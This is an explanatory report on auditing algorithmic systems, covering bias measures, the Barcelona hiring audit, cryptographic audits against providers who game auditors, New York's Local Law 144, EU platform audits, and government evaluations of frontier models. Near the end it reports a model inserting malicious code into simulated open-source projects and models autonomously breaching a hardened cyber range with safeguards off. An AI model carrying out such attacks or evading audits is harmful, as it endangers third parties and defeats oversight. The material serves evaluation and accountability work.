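Auditors can use test accounts to imitate users over time. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta used simulated browser profiles and found that Google showed fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs to profiles set to female. The method suits services that respond to users' past behavior, such as job sites and social media. It needs several identical accounts in each group, because two identical accounts may be shown different things by chance. Its main weakness is that artificial users may not behave like real ones.

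An analysis of decision records examines what happened to real people, including the effects of human decisions, which tests with paired inputs leave out. However, causes are harder to identify from records. If a program rejects women more often than men, the reason may be bias or a difference in qualifications, and the auditor can separate the two only if the records include qualifications.

Code review can reveal explicit rules, such as a filter that removes everyone over 50, and can confirm which data the system uses. It is less effective at revealing behaviour that a model has learned. Amsterdam's Smart Check wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, even though its inputs included neither gender nor ethnic background.

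### Demographic parity

To report on bias, an auditor has to choose a measure. A common one is demographic parity, which holds when a system gives a favourable decision to the same share of each group. For two groups, *A* and *B*, the gap is

gap = P(approved | group *A*) − P(approved | group *B*).

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply to a bank for a loan, and its software approves 300 of the men (50 percent) and 160 of the women (40 percent). The gap is 10 percentage points. Auditors often report the ratio as well, here 40/50 = 0.8. Under US employment guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. EU law has no equivalent threshold.

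Demographic parity is easy to calculate because it requires only the decisions and each applicant's group, but it ignores whether the decisions were correct. The bank could close the gap by lending to 40 more women who cannot repay, which would help neither the bank nor the women. A gap also doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in income or debts. Parity across all applicants can hide large gaps within particular groups, as an audit in Barcelona found.

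### The Barcelona employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the employer's requirements into keywords and filters. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns a list of profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist by hand, and the employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

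Galdón-Clavell audited all seven stages of this process for the auditing firm Eticas (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026). The data ran from September 2017 to September 2022 and had about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked quite different once Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by type and salary.

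| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–€24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

Women did as well as men in part-time and low-paid jobs but worse in the others. The vacancies matched to women had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men, and lower in 15 of 20 sectors. Among people aged 46 to 55, the process shortlisted 10.4 percent of women and 13.3 percent of men. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

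Testing TalentClue alone would probably have missed much of this, because the analysts chose the keywords, could filter by sex and age, and made the final selection without written criteria. An auditor could have submitted paired profiles, found that the platform ranked men and women equally, and declared it fair. The agency kept no record of the analysts' searches or of the people the platform left out. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to overall hiring rates, such as New York's mandatory bias audits, would have passed the agency.

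The audit did not establish what caused the disparities, because TalentClue's matching method was secret, even from the agency, and the data did not include qualifications or experience. The platform may be entirely fair or the main cause. Nearly a quarter of the entries also lacked the candidate's gender, and the agency did not systematically learn what employers decided, so the reassuring hiring figures are less reliable than they look. One person can appear in many entries, so the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the results are. The gaps in full-time and mid-salary jobs are still large enough to justify an investigation, which could start with the missing records.

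An audit's findings would also have depended on the year it examined. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates also fell, from about 18 to 9 percent, but the gap shrank proportionally more.

### Auditing how the parts work together

The Barcelona audit examined system integration, meaning how components, people and surroundings work together. Such audits are routine in aviation, where failures can be deadly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had changed how the control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors.

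Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that treat integration as central, and found 58. They identified three places to look for faults: between components of one system, for example when software garbles patient records on their way to a diagnostic model; between a system and its surroundings, as when doctors misread its advice; and between AI systems, as when one model's summary of a patient's history feeds into another model's prediction.

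About two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. Fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard, and most of the audits had no independent outside auditor. Some auditors measured only a model's accuracy and presented the result as the performance of the whole system. Access was a major obstacle because the necessary information is often spread across several companies. Only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside suppliers. The search relied mainly on academic databases and ended in November 2024, so it may have missed audits by companies and community groups, as well as more recent work. The findings still suggest that Barcelona's difficulty in getting information from its supplier is common.

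### When the auditor gets different answers

An auditor who relies on a provider's answers assumes that ordinary users get the same ones. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords they used, ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The regulators' search results therefore looked much cleaner than Meta's advertising as a whole.

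An audited system can also differ from the one in normal use without any intention to deceive. Facebook changed its algorithm without notice while outside researchers were studying its effect on political polarisation in 2020. With or without deception, the auditor's conclusion may not apply to what users normally see.

If an audit uses 400 cases, 200 from each group, each answer changes the demographic parity gap by half a percentage point, so altering two answers is enough to hide a one-point gap. Repeating some queries through a customer's account can expose such changes. Researchers have also worked out what an auditor can guarantee when most of the answers have to come from the provider.

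#### Why public reference data are not enough

An auditor might compare the provider's answers with a public dataset with known correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this does not protect the auditor from manipulation. In the paper's model, the auditor checks whether the answers are fair, meaning the parity gap is zero, and whether they are plausible given what the auditor knows about the task.

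A provider that knows exactly which answers the auditor will find plausible can always supply answers that pass both the plausibility and fairness checks, as long as at least one plausible set of answers is fair. Any audit worth holding meets this condition, because if no plausible answers were fair, the auditor could fail the provider without asking it anything. A larger public dataset does not prevent this manipulation, because the provider can see it too.

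#### What private knowledge adds

The auditor is in a better position with a private set of cases whose correct answers it knows. A provider that alters its answers to look fair may then make too many mistakes on those cases. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculated the chance of catching it. Let *τ* be the largest error that the auditor accepts as honest, and *δ* the smallest error that any perfectly fair set of answers would make on the private cases. The chance of detection depends on the number of cases and on the ratio *δ*/*τ*:

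- If *δ* = *τ*, the auditor always detects the manipulation.
- If *δ* = 0, the auditor never does. The correct answers are already equal across the groups, so making biased answers look fair does not require any mistakes on the private cases.

The calculation assumes yes-or-no decisions, a provider that alters as few answers as possible, and an auditor who considers all plausible models equally likely. It also assumes that an honest provider's error is always below *τ*. An auditor who sets *τ* too low would break this assumption and accuse an honest company whose model is merely mediocre.

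In experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities, providers could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the number of audit cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a provider could hide fell to almost nothing for recognising smiles. In the other tasks, including predicting whether someone had a job, providers could still hide some unfairness however many cases the auditor used. Altered answers about smiles stand out because good models agree about them, but models make more mistakes about employment, so altered answers can pass for ordinary errors. Private data will therefore help least in areas such as hiring, where people disagree about the correct answer.

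#### Oblivious audits

Godinot and colleagues protect the auditor by hiding from the provider which answers the auditor reads. The two first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so it cannot change them later. The auditor then picks a random sample and reads only those answers, using private information retrieval, which fetches items from a database without revealing which ones were fetched.

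The cryptography prevents the provider from learning which cases are in the sample, and the auditor from learning any answers outside it. The limit on what the auditor learns should make the method more acceptable to companies with trade secrets. The method is also fast, taking about a tenth of a second to fetch one answer from a one-gigabyte database.

A provider can still alter its answers to the candidate cases as a whole. To catch this, the auditor includes some "canaries", cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. If the provider has altered a share *s* of its answers, the chance that at least one of *k* canaries reveals it is

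1 − (1 − *qs*)ᵏ,

where *q* is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a canary.

Godinot and colleagues estimated how much an oblivious audit improves the chance of catching a provider that tries to hide half of its unfairness from an auditor with 50 canaries. In data on US criminal defendants, with race as the protected trait, the chance rose from 68 percent in an ordinary audit to 90 percent in an oblivious one. In data on credit card customers, with gender as the trait, it rose from 20 to 36 percent. In a collection of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8 percent of cases, it rose from 1.5 to 2.8 percent, so even an oblivious audit would miss nearly all such manipulation.

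These percentages are less certain than the cryptographic guarantees because they depend on a theorem about how many altered answers would be enough for a provider to pass reliably. The theorem does not prove that fewer would be too few. The method also requires the provider's cooperation, so a regulator would probably need legal power to impose it. If the candidate cases do not resemble real use, even an unmanipulated result will be a poor guide to how the system performs in deployment.

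#### Measures that are safe to publish

Keeping a measure secret is awkward for a regulator, since companies reasonably want to know how it will judge them. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) asked when a published measure can still limit harm. They considered a social media company that must keep its average "harm score" below 0.20. The software that scores posts may rate two versions of the same harmful post very differently because of their wording. The average could therefore fall while users saw just as much harmful material.

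Burnat and Davidson's solution is to group equivalent versions in advance and give every version the highest score in its group. In their example, every harmful post then scores at least 0.85, so an average of 0.20 means that harmful posts make up at most 0.20/0.85 = 23.5 percent of what users see. When the software scored each version separately, some harmful posts scored only 0.10. The same calculation gives 200 percent in that case, so the average places no limit on the share of harmful posts.

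The guarantee holds for any mix of listed posts the company shows, but it depends on grouping the posts correctly, with an allowance for errors. It does not cover new versions outside the published list. Burnat and Davidson tested the idea only on artificial data.

### The price of deeper access

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. A model's weights may have been very expensive to produce, and a thief could run a stolen copy without its safeguards. Logs contain personal data. An auditor that works for several competitors could pass what it learns from one to another, even by accident. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that testing a model through its outputs alone can reveal dangerous capabilities before release while keeping security strong.

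Other industries already deal with similar risks. Financial auditors see confidential accounts, and companies planning a merger show sensitive files to small teams that take no part in decisions the information could influence. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparable arrangements for AI, such as having auditors sign a confidentiality agreement and work on the company's premises, using devices the company monitors. But the company should not be able to watch the tests themselves, or it could prepare for the next audit. Software can also let auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

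Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. An audit at even the lowest assurance level might cost more than a young recruitment company earns in a year, though Brundage and colleagues based their estimates on companies at the frontier. Deep access to a model would also be a poor use of money if the main concern were how employers treat applicants. The Barcelona audit relied on the agency's own records, without access to the platform's code. The biggest gaps in its data were qualifications and search terms, which the agency could start recording fairly cheaply.

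An auditor can reasonably begin with the least intrusive access that could answer the question, and ask for more when the results are suspicious or the possible harm is severe. But a provider skilled at hiding problems will give the auditor no grounds for suspicion. For the most dangerous systems, it is therefore safer to arrange deeper access in advance, as the EU has partly done by letting the Commission demand access to general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors already do.

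## What legally required audits have shown

A regulator that relies on voluntary audits, or on researchers getting data, will learn about some systems and miss others. A law can instead require every company in a category to hire an auditor and publish the result, as New York City has done for hiring software and the European Union has done for the largest online platforms.

### Local Law 144

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions by scoring, ranking or classifying job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give applicants who live in the city 10 business days' notice before using the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation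 per day.

Employers are responsible for the audit, although most lease the software from a vendor. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says that the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop the tool. The department does not approve auditors.

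The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who advance) divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.8, as in the bank loan example. The auditor does this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination, such as Black women. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median.

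The 0.8 threshold in US employment guidelines, known as the four-fifths rule, is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or any other pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching this law. It would still risk a claim under the discrimination laws, which a different city agency enforces.

### Why a missing audit did not prove a breach

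*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators acting as job seekers looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. These numbers are very low for a city where hiring software is common, but the study could not determine how many of the other employers had broken the law.

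Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that interviews whoever scores highest on a program therefore needs an audit, while one that gives the same program's score as much weight as work experience does not, even though applicants see no difference between the two.

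An employer with no published audit might also not use such a tool, not know about the law, or still be looking for an auditor. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Some employers may have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. One continuing violation can cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more, so an employer with a bad result has a financial reason to hide it. Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.8, which could be because the tools were fair or because employers with worse results didn't publish them.

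### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 116 audits that a team of six could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The city kept no public collection, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one. The team could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

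In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study measured the share of individual ratios, rather than audits, and found that 96 percent were above 0.8. These results can be compatible. If an audit had 20 independent ratios, each with a 4 percent chance of being below 0.8, there would be a 56 percent chance of at least one low ratio. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

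The ratios are much less clear evidence about any particular employer. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, but an auditor may pool the records of many employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. A company that added 200 applicants to a pool of 50,000 could therefore publish a ratio of 0.9 when its own was 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same underlying results in reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer.

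When historical data are too scarce, the auditor may use "test data", for which the city set no requirements. About 16 percent of the reports used test data, and some of these audits generated applicant scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to be similar across groups, regardless of how the real tool would score them.

The measure for scoring tools also poorly reflects how employers use them. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The audit will report a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, then 8 percent of men and 2 percent of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

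Gerchick and colleagues also struggled to compare reports across years, because the reports often did not identify the tool's version. Without the version, a reader cannot check even the easiest of the five premises, that the audited system is the one in use.

#### How missing data can reverse a result

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and auditors are not allowed to guess. The law requires auditors to report the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several audits those applicants outnumbered the ones who had given it.

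Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change a ratio. Suppose *s* of the *n* known members of a group advanced, and *x* applicants did not give the information. If all *x* belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex and all of them were women, the men's rate would still be 50 percent.

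| How many of the 50 advanced | Women's selection rate | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so the audit leaves them out | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| None | 40/150 = 26.7% | 0.53 |
| 15 | 55/150 = 36.7% | 0.73 |
| All | 90/150 = 60% | 1.20 |

A tool whose published ratio just meets the four-fifths rule could therefore have an actual ratio well below 0.8, or could favour women. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published ratios and found that 70 percent of them could actually have been below 0.8.

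The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the team assumed these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else, the figure dropped to 28 percent, which is still high. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the missing applicants advanced, as in the third row of the table, but the law does not require them to.

### How the city enforced the law

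In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints, but when state auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls were misdirected and never reached the department.

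The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. One company can account for several violations, so the number of companies involved may be smaller. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

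The department took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. Its review therefore could not find employers that committed the most basic breach of the law, using a tool without publishing an audit.

Part of the explanation is a lack of expertise and money. In June 2025, the commissioner at the time told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But the city's technology office was available to help, and the Comptroller found that the department had not consulted it when judging possible violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook either.

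The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because its complaint line did not work and applicants rarely know how an employer weighed a score. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the violations the state had identified.

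The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a much larger budget. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he told the council in May that the department had 409 staff and authority for 561, the most in its history. It also has a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The enforcement results Levine presented concerned matters such as delivery workers' pay and hidden fees. None came under Local Law 144, so the city has yet to show that it is using its added capacity to enforce that law.

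One of the New York City Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with its own online portal for complaints.

### Audits of large platforms in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, it is clear who needs an audit because the European Commission designates each platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and publishes the list, which includes Instagram, TikTok and Google Search. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company fulfils its duties under the Act, such as acting on reports of illegal content, explaining how its software recommends posts, and assessing the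 risks its service poses to children and elections.

For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The Commission's rules for these audits require "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. This takes more testing than "limited assurance", where an auditor says only that nothing wrong came to its attention. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so readers have to read the conclusions on individual duties to tell a minor failure from a general one.

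The company must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month. It sends the report to the Commission and its national authority, and later publishes a version that may leave out confidential information.

The main weakness of these audits is that some of their criteria are undefined. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a searchable archive of its advertisements, but the Act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks, and no agreed standard defines these words. Suppose a platform promises to hide from teenagers any posts that encourage eating disorders. One auditor might confirm that the filter is switched on, while another might set up test accounts in teenagers' names and count the posts that still get through. Both could report a positive conclusion with reasonable assurance, even though only the second measured what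 teenagers see.

The companies published the first reports in late 2024. Auditors, mostly large accounting and consulting firms, generally found that the platforms met most of their duties and failed some. For the vaguer duties, they often relied on the company's own definitions. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, although an independent finding would have been especially useful there.

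The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. The fine did not depend on these audits, as the Commission had announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out. Audits may be more useful for checking whether companies have fixed violations. A company that breaches the Act's special duties for large platforms must submit an action plan that includes an independent audit of whether the company has carried it out.

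### Disclosure or false assurance

Supporters of mandatory audits can point out that much of the evidence against Local Law 144 exists because of the law itself. Without published audits, Gerchick and colleagues would have had nothing to analyse, and the Comptroller could not have checked the city's review. *Null Compliance* also credits the law with creating a market for auditors and a place to experiment with audit methods. Supporters hope later laws can build on this experience.

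*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that draws on New York's and takes effect in October 2027. It requires employers to notify applicants and staff about automated tools, but not to commission audits. It also lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test.

Critics answer that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives people a reason to stop looking for problems. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor claimed its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the team found no published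 audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An employer choosing between auditors has little reason to pay for a stricter one.

The critics are right about many of the New York audits. But the two laws fail in different ways, so a better law could combine parts of both.

| Design feature | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which companies need an audit | Each employer | The Commission |
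| What the auditor measures | A fixed ratio, often unrelated to the employer's actual cut-off | Compliance with each duty, under criteria that can be vague |
| Who receives the result | Anyone who finds it on a website | The Commission, a national authority and the public |
| What a bad result requires | Nothing under this law | A written response within a month |

The most important feature of an audit law is the regulator's control over who is covered. Without it, the regulator cannot tell whether a missing audit means that an employer is exempt or has broken the law. New York could require employers to register every tool that scores applicants and to give a reason if they consider it exempt. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit before using a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. Central publication would also stop employers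 from quietly replacing old results.

The audit then has to measure results for the employer's own applicants at the cut-off the employer uses, and report a range that allows for missing data. Small employers will have too few applicants for a precise answer. They could publish the pooled result beside their own so readers can see how little is known about each employer.

Someone other than the paying client also has to check an auditor's work. The department and the Comptroller reached very different conclusions from the same 32 companies' audits, so collecting reports is not enough. An agency could choose 30 audits at random each year, obtain the underlying data and repeat the calculations. Even a few checks would give auditors a reason to be careful.

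An employer with a low ratio should have to investigate the cause and report to the regulator what it found and changed. An automatic ban below 0.8 would be a mistake, because ratios for small groups can fall below that line by chance and employers could avoid a ban by discouraging applicants from stating their race or sex.

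## Evaluations run by public authorities

In a public evaluation, government staff or experts appointed by the government test the AI system. The authority decides what to look for and can keep its test questions secret. New York's employers and the EU's largest platforms, by contrast, choose and pay their own auditors. These auditors may use the same methods, but their contracts determine what they can examine and for how long.

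OpenAI accepted two such arrangements in November 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months studying OpenAI's models during training, evaluation and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Both evaluators will see a good deal of OpenAI's internal work, but only because OpenAI agreed, and a company that expected bad results could have refused.

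### Compulsory and voluntary testing

Regulators with enforcement powers, such as the EU's AI Office, can demand access to a model and punish a refusal, but government institutes without such powers can test only what companies agree to show them. The best-known example of such an institute is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI cannot order a company to change a model or delay its release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses the institute's original name, describes AISI's purpose as informing policy and supplying technical tools for regulation.

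Companies have nevertheless given AISI many models before release, when problems are easiest to fix. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, but also describes how fragile the arrangement is. In September 2026, according to Politico, the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

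AISI regained access after 17 days. Even a short interruption matters because there can be very little time to test a model before release. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, shortly before its launch.

An institute that depends on goodwill might also soften its findings to keep its access. AISI's published work gives some reason to doubt this. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, a result OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed. This evidence is limited, however, because outsiders cannot see what AISI decides not to publish.

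### The EU's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after the Scientific Panel issues a formal alert. The office does not have to request information before using this second ground. In both cases, it must consult the Board of member-state representatives.

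Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Article 92 does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, whereas a new medicine needs approval before it goes on sale.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The Commission adopted it in July, two weeks before the powers took effect. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission may ask for anything from an ordinary programming interface to the source code, the model's weights and the hosting infrastructure. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running, and to have every level of access the provider's employees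 have.

The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be. A slow connection could make a large test impractical. Detecting a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers takes about 300,000 trials, by the calculation behind the rule of three. These would take three and a half days at one query per second, but almost seven months at one per minute.

The provider may have to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the Commission's queries might prepare its next model for them, or change what the testers see, as Meta did when Japanese regulators searched its advertisements. But without logs, the provider will find it harder to challenge a mistaken result. The Commission should therefore keep a full record of its tests, which it could disclose in a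 dispute.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It may choose members of the Scientific Panel directly or recruit others through an open call. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many people who can test advanced models learned how by working with the companies that make them. Apollo's staff, for example, would have a recent tie to OpenAI for at least a year after their pilot ends. Under the regulation, such ties do not automatically exclude an expert. A provider can also object to an expert.

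If the Commission finds initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request.

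The Commission does not appear to have used its evaluation power yet. In late November 2026, Uuk reported that the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

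The Commission is cautious partly because the law doesn't let it evaluate compliance until it has asked questions and found the answers insufficient. It could act sooner on the ground of systemic risk. Until it does, the best evidence about what public evaluations can achieve comes from the UK.

### The Zero Energy test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks without harming anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's range "The Last Ones", which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, including one called Zero Energy.

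*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find, and its builders followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a company network.

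AISI published the results on 1 December.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two newer models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

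GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence of capability. If its true success rate on this network were below 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of this result, assuming the runs were independent. But all 12 runs targeted the same network, so this figure does not apply to other networks, which may have different weaknesses.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that its results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, because their cyber safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Further tests could help show how the released product would perform without each of these conditions.

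| Condition of the test | What it leaves open | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Whether a customer could get the model to attack a company | The released version, with skilled testers trying to get past its safeguards |
| No active defenders | Whether a security team would notice and stop an attack lasting many hours | A range with alarms and trained staff |
| Extra access from a setup error | Whether the model would have succeeded without it | The same range with the error corrected |
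| Pre-release version | Whether the version on sale is equally capable | A few repeat runs on that version |
| One network | How often the model would succeed elsewhere | Several networks built by different teams |

Switching off the safeguards was reasonable for a test of capability. A regulator deciding how securely OpenAI must store the model's weights would need this result, since a thief could run the model without safeguards. To decide whether the public chatbot is safe to sell, a regulator would also need tests with the safeguards on.

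AISI did not intend the setup error, which makes it harder to dismiss. If the older model had the same extra access, the error cannot explain why only the newer models succeeded, so the evidence of rapid progress is fairly secure. It is less certain that either newer model could have broken in from the intended starting point.

AISI has no enforcement powers, but the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their defences immediately. They can do so whether or not OpenAI's safeguards work.

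### When a model fails a test

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful attack as a lower bound on what a model can do. A failed attack does not establish an upper bound, because the model may have lacked time, suitable tools or good instructions, or may have been unlucky.

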